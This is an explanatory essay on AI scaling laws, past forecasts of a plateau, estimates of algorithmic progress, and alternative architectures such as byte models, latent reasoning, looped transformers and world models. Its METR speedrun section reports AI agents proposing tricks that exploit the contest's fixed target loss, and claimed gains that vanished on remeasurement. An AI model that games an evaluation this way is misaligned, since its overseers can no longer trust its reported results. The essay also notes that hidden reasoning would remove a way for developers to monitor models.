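| 10.8 | 320 | 299 | 188 |
| 14.4 | 640 | 557 | 256 |
| 18 | 1,280 | 977 | 312 |

After seven months, the lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 1.3, far less than the factor of 13 spanned by METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone. After 18 months, only the low ceiling would be obvious, not the one at 4,000 hours. METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its data. It has seen no slowdown, and with only the early part of the curve, small changes in the data lead to very different ceilings.

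The unbroken trend is therefore evidence against a ceiling near the present level, but it provides hardly any evidence about a ceiling a hundred times higher. Progress could also stop more abruptly than a logistic curve would predict, for example if a necessary resource ran out, and the earlier data would then give even less warning.

### Earlier forecasts of a plateau

The best scores on the Epoch index began rising faster in April 2024, because developers had begun to train models to reason. That November, many commentators concluded from two news reports that AI progress in general was stalling. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. A month later, OpenAI presented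 o3, which scored far above GPT-4o.

The reports about Orion itself proved more accurate. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it scored below the smaller reasoning model o1. The slowdown in pretraining was real but temporary. For about a year it was reasonable to think that larger pretraining runs were no longer worth the money, but that view became much harder to defend in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss fell far below GPT-4.5's.

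GPT-5 renewed the debate about a plateau in August 2025. Many users found the model disappointing, and Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would follow if AI did not get much better. The measurements gave little support to the idea of a stall. In October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to more than two hours between January and August. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25% during the year. The three judged further improvement more likely than a plateau. By April 2026, the best score was 44.7% and the time horizon had reached 12 hours.

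In each of these episodes, people saw one model or method disappoint and inferred a limit on the whole field, while developers were already improving models in another way. None of the forecasts named a level that models would never pass. Three false alarms in two years are too short a record to show that the next one will also be false.

Forecasters who extrapolated growth have guessed both too low and too high. In April 2026 Lee calculated that models would manage week-long tasks some time in 2027 if the horizon kept doubling every six or seven months, but GPT-6 Astra managed them in 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. By contrast, the scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, had models completing software tasks several months long by late 2026, which Naam estimates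 is more than 100 times the length of the tasks they complete reliably in real work.

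## How new methods change the scaling curve

New methods have repeatedly upset forecasts of a plateau. Most let developers reach the same loss with less computation. The transformer's advantage over earlier designs also grew with scale. Neither kind of gain changes the loss floor, but a gain that grows with scale can determine whether getting near the floor is practical.

### Three effects on one formula

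The relation between loss and computing power usually takes the form

L = E + k/C^a,

where C is the number of operations used in training, E is the level that loss approaches, and k and a depend on the method. The 2022 scaling law reduces to this formula if developers divide computation between parameters and text in the best proportion, and the exponent a is then about 0.154.

A new method can lower k, raise a or change E. Suppose E is 1.9, k is 100 and a is 0.1. One improvement lowers k to 80. Another raises a to 0.12 and matches the old method's performance at 10²⁰ operations.

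| Operations | Loss, old method | Loss, smaller k | Loss, larger exponent | Computation saved by the larger exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.90 | 2.70 | 2.90 | none |
| 10²² | 2.53 | 2.40 | 2.48 | 2.5-fold |
| 10²⁴ | 2.30 | 2.22 | 2.23 | 6.3-fold |
| 10²⁶ | 2.15 | 2.10 | 2.09 | 16-fold |

Lowering k from 100 to 80 reduces the compute needed for a given result by the same factor at every scale, (100/80)^(1/0.1), or about 9.3. Raising the exponent saves no compute at 10²⁰ operations, so a laboratory that tested it only at that scale would drop it. Above about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, however, it saves more than lowering k does.

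If computation grows fourfold a year, the smaller k brings every loss forward by 1.6 years. The larger exponent brings a loss of 2.0 forward by 2.8 years and a loss of 1.91 by 5.5 years. All three curves still approach 1.9, so both improvements change only when a given loss is reached. That date can matter as much as a ceiling, since a loss that takes 10³⁰ operations may never be reached.

Only a change in E moves the level that loss approaches. Longer context can lower E, and a design that can't use distant text has a higher E. A different training objective changes what the loss measures, so researchers can't compare the old and new values of E and have to compare the models' abilities instead.

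### Exponents across designs

Early evidence suggested that the exponent hardly depends on the design. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on growing amounts of data. Error fell as a power of the amount of data, and better designs lowered the error at every data size without increasing the exponent. But their language models were all recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size, so the comparison couldn't show whether a transformer would have a larger one.

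In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the most common recurrent networks before the transformer. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did, but they stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while transformers kept improving through a context of about 1,000. In the formula, this looks like a higher E for LSTMs on long passages, though larger LSTMs might have used more of the context.

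In 2022, Tay and colleagues compared ten designs, including transformer variants and networks without attention, at many sizes. The best design at one size was often not the best at another, which couldn't happen if every design had the same exponent and differed only in k.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured exponents for LSTMs and transformers on the same web text. Their models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. They assumed a floor of 1.9 and fitted the remaining gap:

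| Design | k | a | Extra computation that halves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | about 31,000-fold |
| Transformer, early style | 74.9 | 0.089 | about 2,400-fold |
| Transformer, modern style | 86.2 | 0.093 | about 1,700-fold |

The transformer's advantage grew as the models improved. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. But the scaling curve's exponent barely changed when the researchers replaced several components of the modern transformer with early ones, or used a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

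These results largely reconcile the earlier ones. Most improvements barely change the exponent, as Hestness and colleagues found, but an occasional new design changes it more. The experiment probably understates the transformer's advantage, because the passages were only 128 tokens long and LSTMs fall behind mainly on longer ones. The short passages may also explain why separate fits gave a floor close to 1.9 for all three designs.

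### How much progress came from a few changes

From their collection of published results, Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halved the computation needed for a given loss about every eight months, with an interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a 22,000-fold gain, but they warned that no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Versions of their analysis in which the exponents changed over time predicted new results about as well as their preferred version. The data are therefore consistent with both a steady stream of inventions and a few that made the curve steeper.

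Gundlach and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by testing individual inventions. In their small models, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, saved a factor of 7.9 together. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The researchers then used the fitted curves to estimate savings at 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for typical notable models of 2023:

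| Change | Computation saved |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by the 2020 rule | 352-fold |
| From the 2020 sizing rule to the 2022 rule | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes in the top rows make up 88% of the total. The corrected sizing rule shows that a gain can grow with scale even when the design stays the same. For a hundredfold increase in computation, the 2020 rule recommended a model 29 times as large but only 3.5 times as much text. The 2022 rule recommends roughly ten times as much of each. A developer who followed the 2020 rule would have moved further from the best ratio of model size to text with each larger model. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the wasted computation would be more than a hundredfold by 10²⁶ operations.

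The total of 3,360 is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. Varying the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes account for most of the gain throughout that range, so their share is more certain than the total.

A single invention whose advantage grows with model size can look like many years of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, gives a hypothetical case in which developers switched to transformers in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards. If the advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold by 2025 because models became larger, an analyst who measured progress against LSTMs would report a tenfold improvement in methods over those seven years. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for the same series of models, methods improve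 by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

The past rate of improvement is a poor guide to how many inventions researchers will make, because part of the improvement came from building larger models. That part would have stopped if computing power had stopped growing.

### Estimates from 2026

Newer estimates differ widely, mainly because they count different things. Patel and Han found that better data and better model designs together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year from 2019 to 2025, or about 15-fold over the six years. Their separate estimates, 12.0-fold for data and 3.7-fold for designs, would multiply to about 44-fold, so the two gains seem to overlap, although some of the difference may be noise. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, too few to show much of any gain that depends on scale.

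*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that improvements to the core design and training algorithm since 2018 have saved less than a factor of ten, excluding the transformer itself and the 2022 sizing rule. The author checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The author suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient programming and 8 from better data. The split is a guess, but it shows how costs could fall a lot without a large improvement in design.

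Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Its best guess is a tenfold improvement a year.

| Estimate | What it counts | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core algorithms since 2018, without the transformer or the 2022 rule | about 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Designs and data, small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold |
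| Gundlach and colleagues | Designs and sizing rules, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | All pretraining methods, 2012 to 2023 | about 2.8-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training methods and data | about 10-fold (2 to 50) |

An Epoch AI article questions the high estimate, in which efficiency improves tenfold each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold difference in efficiency, yet their designs are fairly similar. Better data and efficiency gains that increase with scale could explain much of the difference. Growth in scale can't be the whole explanation, because models also improved during a year in which training computation hardly grew.

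The scale-dependent part may be larger than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They attributed a constant twofold saving to mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that put the saving at 7-fold for 10²² operations and 20-fold for 10²⁰. The saving grows with computation in both studies, though their estimates of its size differ.

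The evidence is mixed on whether better data selection improves scaling. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Sorscher and colleagues in which a good way of selecting training examples made error fall faster than any power law. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped small training runs but became harmful with enough computation. Patel and Han suggest that filtering stops helping because a large model has room to learn from mediocre text without learning less from the good text.

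### What might set the exponent

Sharma and Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the scaling exponent depends on the dimension of the data's structure. Photographs may have a million pixels each, but if they differ only in the camera angle and the brightness of a lamp, two numbers describe each one. The photographs then lie on a two-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images.

Let d be the dimension of that surface. In the theory, a network divides the surface into small regions and fits a simple function in each. With N parameters it can afford about N regions, so the width s of a region is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a straight line or flat plane in each region, its error is proportional to s². The loss grows with the square of the error, so the gap to the floor is proportional to

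s⁴ = N^(−4/d).

With four dimensions, doubling the number of parameters halves the gap. With 40 dimensions, halving it takes 1,024 times as many parameters, because the network has to cover far more directions.

Sharma and Kaplan found good agreement with their theory in artificial tasks whose dimension they could control. The theory is harder to test on language. The 2022 scaling law has an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, which would mean about 12 dimensions, while the 2020 law has an exponent of 0.076, which would mean about 53. The laws differ partly because the 2020 one doesn't include a floor on the loss, so fitted exponents alone can't confirm the theory.

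Bahri and colleagues extended the theory to cover the amount of training data. In image recognition, they found that merging categories into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while using other images or adding noise changed it considerably. Differences among language models also suggest that data matter. The exponent for computation was 0.093 in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues and 0.154 in the 2022 scaling law. Both used transformers, but the text and tokens were different.

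If d depends only on the data, designs that fit equally good approximations in each region should have the same exponent. That would explain why most changes to the transformer have had so little effect on the exponent. According to the theory, one way to raise it is to fit a better approximation in each region, which can work if the data are smooth. A cruder approximation can lower it. For example, a network that used a constant instead of a straight line in each region would have an exponent of 2/d instead of 4/d.

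The other is to exploit structure that makes the problem simpler than it looks. Suppose a quantity depends on 20 variables but is a sum of ten parts, each of which depends on only two. Learning the ten parts separately raises the exponent from 4/20, or 0.2, to 4/2, or 2. Language may well contain structure that transformers don't yet exploit, but nobody knows how much. The theory also concerns only how quickly the gap to the floor closes, so a better exponent would not change the floor itself.

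### AI as an inventor of methods

Pachocki thinks AI may find such improvements soon. In OpenAI's post on perplexity, he wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He points to mathematics, where groundbreaking results came suddenly after OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. He concedes that neural network research relies more on experiments, but notes that the field has often missed simple insights for years. The 2020 sizing rule is an example, since correcting it required no new design.

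The need for experiments seriously weakens the comparison. A computer can check a proof without a data centre, but a gain that grows with scale may not show up in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computing power could therefore hold back the discovery of methods as well as their use. But their own experiment, whose final runs took three days on eight older-generation graphics processors, suggests that researchers can detect a large change in the exponent with little computing power. An AI system could run many such experiments, although it would still have to confirm the best candidates at full scale.

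METR has studied how well AI does this kind of research in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight H100 processors and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. In April, METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 people had set since May 2024. These cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, and fairly simple changes accounted for about 21-fold of it. The contest also produced the optimizer Muon, which developers later adopted for large models such as Kimi K2.

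AI agents shared credit with people for four of the records. METR judged none of the four ideas deep, but saw little difference between them and a random sample of recent human ideas. One agent noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, a fault that people had overlooked for months.

In July, METR (2026) reported an experiment in which six models worked alone on the contest. Each started from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on experiments with 32 H100 processors. METR then remeasured the claimed improvements, because training times vary by chance, so an agent that keeps its best result will seem to make progress even without a real improvement.

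The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in this check. GPT-5.5 produced a real speed-up of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, equal to one or two typical human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of their ideas but described most of them as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely of the same few settings. Its best idea was a faster way to load the data, which it found by studying how long each training step took. Both models also proposed tricks that worked only because the target loss was fixed, such as switching off part of the training just before reaching it.

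To compare the models with people, METR calculated an expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which people would achieve the same improvement for the same money, and beyond which they become the better buy. From interviews with two leading contestants and estimates by an AI model, METR put the human cost of a 1% speed-up at about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. The result depends heavily on that figure:

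| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR estimates that people have put $250,000 of labour into the contest, far more than even the largest of these sums. A 1% speed-up took people about as much work when the record stood at three minutes as when it stood at one and a half, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The two contestants said that the remaining ideas were becoming harder to find, but that their better tools and intuition made up for this.

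The experiment is good evidence that mid-2026 models working alone were not yet producing many advances in quick succession, but it is weak evidence about 2027. As The Decoder points out, it did not include newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and did not test people and AI working together. METR later studied Anthropic and attributed most of the acceleration there to AI. The contest also rewards speed at one small scale. An agent could win by making k smaller or by using the processors better, while an invention that raised the exponent might not help.

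OpenAI could show which kind of progress it is making by plotting loss against training computation for its methods from before and after early 2026. If the newer methods gave a lower curve with the same exponent, OpenAI would reach each future loss a fixed time sooner. A larger exponent would mean that the newer methods' advantage was still growing. Without such a plot, the faster fall that Cotra and Denain measured could reflect either kind of progress or much larger training runs.

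## Proposed changes to tokens, reasoning, memory and objective

Language models read text in tokens, write their reasoning as text, keep fixed weights after training and learn by predicting the next token. Critics blame each of these design choices for some limit, and researchers have built alternatives to all four. Several of the alternatives save computation or memory, and some add skills such as spelling. So far no experiment shows that any of them raises the best performance language models can reach.

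### Bytes and learned chunks

A tokenizer splits text into pieces called tokens before the model processes it. ChatGPT's tokenizer splits "LMU München" into "LM", "U" and "München", according to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the model doesn't directly receive the letters in "München". A model could process bytes instead, with roughly one byte per letter. But a token averages about 4.5 bytes, so a transformer that handles each byte separately does several times as much computation on the same text.

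Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, reduced this cost by grouping bytes into patches of varying length:

1. A small language model predicts each next byte, and a new patch begins wherever its uncertainty exceeds a threshold.
2. A small transformer turns each patch into one list of numbers.
3. The large transformer, which does most of the work, runs once per patch.
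4. Another small transformer turns the result back into bytes.

After "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict. Once "M" is there, the rest of "Mozart" is easy enough for the small networks to predict.

Researchers at Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind on 4.5 trillion bytes. It averaged 61.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for a token model trained with the same amount of compute. The difference was much larger on CUTE, a test of manipulating letters and words, where the byte model scored 54.1% and the token model 27.5%. Llama 3.1, a token model trained on 16 times as much text, scored 20.0%, so more text doesn't fix this weakness. Patches averaging eight bytes would also cut inference compute by nearly half.

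Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, let the network learn the boundaries itself. Their design, H-Net, computes a list of numbers at each byte and compares it with the previous one:

p = ½ (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two lists after a learned transformation. A new chunk starts where p is at least one half. A second stage can group these chunks into larger ones. With equal computation and the same 100 billion tokens of text, a two-stage H-Net averaged 58.2% on seven tests, and a token transformer with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 55.5%.

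Evidence on how H-Nets scale is mixed. *From Tokens to Bytes I*, published in October 2026 by Cartesia, which helped develop the design, reports that learned chunks cut computation by up to three to five times. It also reports that a larger H-Net outperformed an open 3-billion-parameter transformer while using a tenth of the computation and data. *scaling laws byte*, published on main-horse's personal website, reports that H-Nets caught up with token models at 10¹⁷ operations but fell behind again at 10¹⁸. Those runs may have been too small, because the two-stage model of Hwang and colleagues also started behind and, by the figures in their paper, needed roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ operations to catch up.

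Developers can also convert finished token models. The converted models in *Bolmo* (2025), with 1 and 7 billion parameters, match or surpass leading token models of the same size. According to LMU Munich, such a conversion takes less than 1% of the usual training. The German company Aleph Alpha converted the largest model, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, in *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026). Its converted models beat the originals on most benchmarks, though the company did little testing of mathematics or code.

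The gains from conversion have been modest, which suggests that tokens were not severely limiting these models. This evidence is not conclusive, because the central network had learned from tokens before the conversion.

### A token ceiling at one model size

In *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing that a change of this kind alters where models level off. They trained models with 1.28 billion parameters in their layers on up to a trillion bytes of text, far more than the scaling law recommends for that size, and fitted curves to estimate where each type would level off. The table gives the results for models that learned from ordinary text, with accuracy averaged over six benchmarks.

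| Input | Computation on the same text | Fitted limit on loss, bits per byte | Fitted limit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 0.957 | 46.0% |
| Bytes | 4.8 times | 0.897 | 51.2% |
| Bytes, with a marker after each token | 6.3 times | 0.889 | 51.6% |

The token models did better with little computation but then leveled off, while the byte models kept improving. When the models instead learned to match a larger model's predictions, the fitted limits were 48.4% for tokens and 52.4% for bytes with markers.

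These limits are extrapolations. To match the token model's limit of 48.4%, the byte model would need an estimated 6.3 × 10²² operations, more than five times as many as the largest run used. Lower loss is also a poor guide to benchmark performance here. At about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, the byte models had lower loss than the token model trained on ordinary text but did worse on the benchmarks.

The order of the limits also follows the amount of computation spent on each piece of text, so the bytes may not be the cause. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Byte Language Models*, using models of up to 3 billion parameters. Byte models had lower loss than token models with the same number of parameters, but higher loss for the same computation. Running a token model's layers four times per token closed most of the gap between models of equal size. Much of the advantage of bytes therefore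 seems to come from extra computation, which a token model can also use.

Most importantly, the limits hold only for models of about this size. Marathe and colleagues used predictions from a larger token model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for training. Its loss on the same text was 0.855, below every fitted limit in the study, so making the token model bigger was enough to get below its limit.

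### Reasoning in hidden states

When a model writes out its reasoning, its last layers can pass results back to its first layers only through the token it writes. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits. The model picks that token using the last layer's output, called the hidden state, which may contain thousands of numbers.

Coconut, a method from 2024, skips the token. As *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes, it feeds the last hidden state straight back in as the next input. Training begins with written reasoning and replaces its steps one stage at a time, until the model writes only the answer. A related method, Soft Thinking, feeds back a weighted mixture of tokens. If a model searching for a route gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, the next input is

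0.6 × (numbers for "left") + 0.4 × (numbers for "right"),

so both options stay open. Ordinary sampling would have chosen one of them.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites work in which hidden states hold several lines of reasoning at once. It also cites a proof that high certainty helps a model carry out exact steps but makes it explore less. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) found that right and wrong hidden reasoning looked almost the same across many attempts sampled from a Coconut model, which makes it hard to pick the best attempt. People also can't read hidden reasoning, so developers would lose a way to monitor their models.

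The first Coconut experiments used GPT-2, and *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) applied the training procedure to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes newer methods that refine a whole block of hidden thoughts together instead of producing them one by one. In principle, none of these methods lets a transformer solve new kinds of problems, since one that writes enough text can already do any polynomial-time calculation. But hidden reasoning might need far fewer steps than written reasoning.

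Looped transformers add computation to each pass without adding parameters. The first few layers run once, a middle block runs several times on its own output, and the last layers predict the token. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a finding that a shallow looped model nearly matches an ordinary transformer of the same total depth, counting repeated layers, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

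On general text, repeated layers are worth less than new ones. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models and fitted a scaling law in which a block of N parameters that runs r times counts as

N × r^0.46

parameters. A block of 100 million parameters that runs four times thus counts as about 190 million, but costs as much to run as 400 million. The looped models had higher loss than ordinary models with the same training computation. In a check with about 20 times as much computation as the largest fitted run, the gap was still 0.06. Separate fits put the loss floor at 1.56 for ordinary models and at 1.56 to 1.69 for looped ones, so nothing suggests that looping lowers it.

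*Parcae* (2026) reports the opposite result, with looped models reaching a lower loss and scoring 1.2 to 2.0 points higher on benchmarks. The results differ because Parcae held the number of parameters fixed, so the ordinary models could use the same computation only by training on more text. Schwethelm and colleagues let the ordinary models have more parameters. Looping therefore looks useful when text is scarce or when memory is limited, as on a phone.

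Looping may help reasoning more than text prediction. Schwethelm and colleagues cite comparisons at equal computation in which looped models trailed ordinary models in loss and factual knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning benchmarks. Running extra loops might also help with hard questions, but the gain from extra loops levelled off in the Parcae experiments, and *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) calls the scaling of such models unreliable.

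### Learning after training

A language model doesn't get better at a project over months as a person does, because its weights stay fixed after training and it loses whatever it worked out during a job once the text leaves its context. This could matter a lot, since METR estimates that experts who know a project may work up to ten times as fast as newcomers.

*Titans* (2025), from Google researchers, adds a memory whose weights keep changing while the model reads. The memory is a small network that learns to return a stored value v when it receives a key k. In simplified form, each new piece of text changes its weights M by

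M ← (1 − a) M − b × (gradient of the squared error in recalling v from k),

where a sets how fast it forgets and b how fast it learns. Suppose the memory holds only one number, forgets nothing and moves halfway towards each new value. If it holds 4 and the text gives 5, it moves to 4.5, but if the text gives 10, it moves to 7. Surprising information therefore leaves a stronger trace.

In the experiments, Titans handled more than 2 million tokens. It outperformed transformers with the same context window, but was only competitive with transformers that could see the whole text. This suggests that the memory mainly makes long texts practical to process and doesn't lead to better answers than seeing the whole text. *Titans Revisited* (2025) rebuilt the design and confirmed that the memory helps when a model reads text in chunks. But updating the memory while the rest of the network stayed frozen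 wasn't enough for meaningful learning.

Nested learning, which some of the same Google researchers proposed later in 2025, updates different parts of a network at different rates. Fast-changing parts can hold details of the current conversation, while slow-changing parts keep lasting knowledge. The method is meant to let a model learn new things without overwriting what it already knows, which often happens when developers simply continue training.

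Long contexts already give models some memory. A person who hears and reads 200 million tokens by the age of 18 takes in about 30,000 a day, so a context of a million tokens holds roughly a month of reading and conversation. A model can also keep notes in files and search them later, and developers can train the next version on data that users let them keep. These methods may be enough for remembering facts about a project, such as why a team chose one database over another.

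It is less clear whether notes can replace practice. Someone can read violin instructions for a month and still play badly. Long contexts also take a lot of compute, because ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so ten times as much text means a hundred times as many comparisons. Researchers could test whether notes are enough by giving two copies of a model the same six months of work on one project. One copy would keep only notes, and the other would also update its weights. Researchers could then compare the copies on new tasks from that project, and on unrelated tasks to see what the second copy had forgotten.

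### Predicting something other than the next token

Next-token training gives unimportant words as much weight as decisive ones, and it makes the model write from left to right. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) proposes the mildest alternative, which keeps this objective but also has the model predict "concepts", each covering several tokens. With ten extra layers for concepts, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 33.3, compared with 34.1 for ten extra ordinary layers, a small gain in efficiency.

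Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks, fill in all positions together and refine them over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5* describes one with 8 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens. Before further training, it averaged 63.9% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for the ordinary model Qwen2.5 7B. After further training, it scored 67.1% and Qwen2.5 scored 77.1%, a gap its developers attribute to the reinforcement learning that only Qwen2.5 had received. Google's DiffusionGemma writes about four times as fast as a similar ordinary model but scores lower, so the gain from diffusion so far has been speed.

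LeCun wants a bigger change. A film of a tree in the wind contains thousands of moving leaves, and a model that predicts every pixel must spend effort on details nobody can foresee. His design, called JEPA, works on summaries:

1. One network turns the visible part of a scene into a list of numbers.
2. Another predicts the list for a hidden or future part.
3. Training reduces the distance between the predicted list and the real one.

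The summary can omit the leaves and keep the position of the trunk. A network that produced the same summary for every scene would predict perfectly but learn nothing, so training needs a safeguard against this.

Such a system is a world model, which predicts how the world changes, including in response to actions. A robot can use one to plan by predicting the outcomes of several movements and choosing the movement whose outcome is closest to its goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video and then from under 62 hours of robot recordings. Transformer reports that a robot using it could move objects it had never seen before when told to.

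LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend planning with world models to abstract tasks, such as breaking down a product launch into steps. For now, such planning works only on short and specific tasks. Researchers have tested V-JEPA 2 on video and robots, so its results can't show whether the approach would surpass language models in mathematics or law.

### Learning from experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that human data sets the limit. They say imitation can make a system competent at many things but not superhuman, and that developers have nearly used up what human data can teach in fields such as mathematics and science. Under their proposal, future systems would learn from long streams of their own actions, with rewards that come from the world,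 such as a pupil's exam results or a patient's heart rate.

The essay's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The essay also claims that the same approach will work in fields that have no exact checker, which is harder to support. Basing rewards on measured outcomes could remove one obstacle in those fields, because a human judge may not recognise an unusually good lesson, but the system that taught it would still be rewarded if exam results improved.

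Such rewards are slow to arrive. A coding model can run a thousand tests in minutes, but a tutoring model may take a year to get one exam result. That result also depends on the pupil's health and other teachers. Exam results can be misleading too, because a tutor can raise them by teaching only what will be on the exam.

Learning from experience isn't necessarily efficient, either. The Transformer article's writer learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, over 100,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, because a learner driver has already spent years watching how objects and other people move.

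### Whether transformers need replacing

Sceptics draw on both kinds of argument. LeCun doubts that a network trained on text can represent the world as people do. Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks further progress again depends on research. Transformer replies that scaling still works and that little hard evidence suggests it will soon stop. Language models might reach any given level of ability before an alternative is ready.

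The alternatives have been tested at far smaller scales. The table's estimates of training computation use the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, multiplied by the number of passes for looped models.

| Change | Largest known test from scratch | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 8 billion parameters, 12 trillion tokens | about 6 × 10²³ |
| Bytes | 7 billion parameters, nearly 4 trillion words | about 2 × 10²³ |
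| Looped layers | about 3 billion parameters, trillions of tokens | 10²³ or more |
| Nested learning | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | about 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Titans | 760 million parameters, 30 billion tokens | about 10²⁰ |

Training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, over 30 times as many as the diffusion model and more than 100,000 times as many as Titans. Companies may have run larger tests in private. Small experiments could miss an advantage that grows with scale, or equally exaggerate one that fades.

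Developers have often combined new ideas with the transformer. Wang and colleagues note that the language model Qwen3.5 uses a modern form of recurrent network, the transformer's main earlier rival, in three of every four layers and ordinary attention in the fourth. The large network inside the Byte Latent Transformer and the networks in V-JEPA 2 are transformers. Silver and Sutton's proposal concerns what a system learns from and would work with many designs.

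This weakens the case for starting again but also makes the dispute harder to settle. If every successful hybrid counts as a transformer, no result could show that transformers have a ceiling. To test this fairly, researchers have to specify in advance which parts of the architecture may change.

### How to tell whether a ceiling has moved

A new design has a higher ceiling, rather than just better efficiency, only if the old one could never match it with more resources. To show this, researchers would have to give each design its best model size, training and length of reasoning. On a scale without a maximum score, the old design would have to stop improving over several tenfold increases in resources while the new one kept improving. For example, ordinary transformers might stay at a time horizon of 400 hours through a hundredfold increase in computation, while a model with a changing memory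 might pass 1,000 hours with the same resources. Researchers could then give the old design extra loops or better notes to test whether a simpler change would close the gap.

Nobody can run this experiment on overall ability yet, because the performance of ordinary language models hasn't levelled off. A narrower version could test a skill at which they remain weak. The leading models still misread simple pictures, for example, and extra reasoning helps them little. If larger transformers kept making these mistakes but a world model trained on the same images didn't, that would be the first good evidence that changing the objective had raised a limit.
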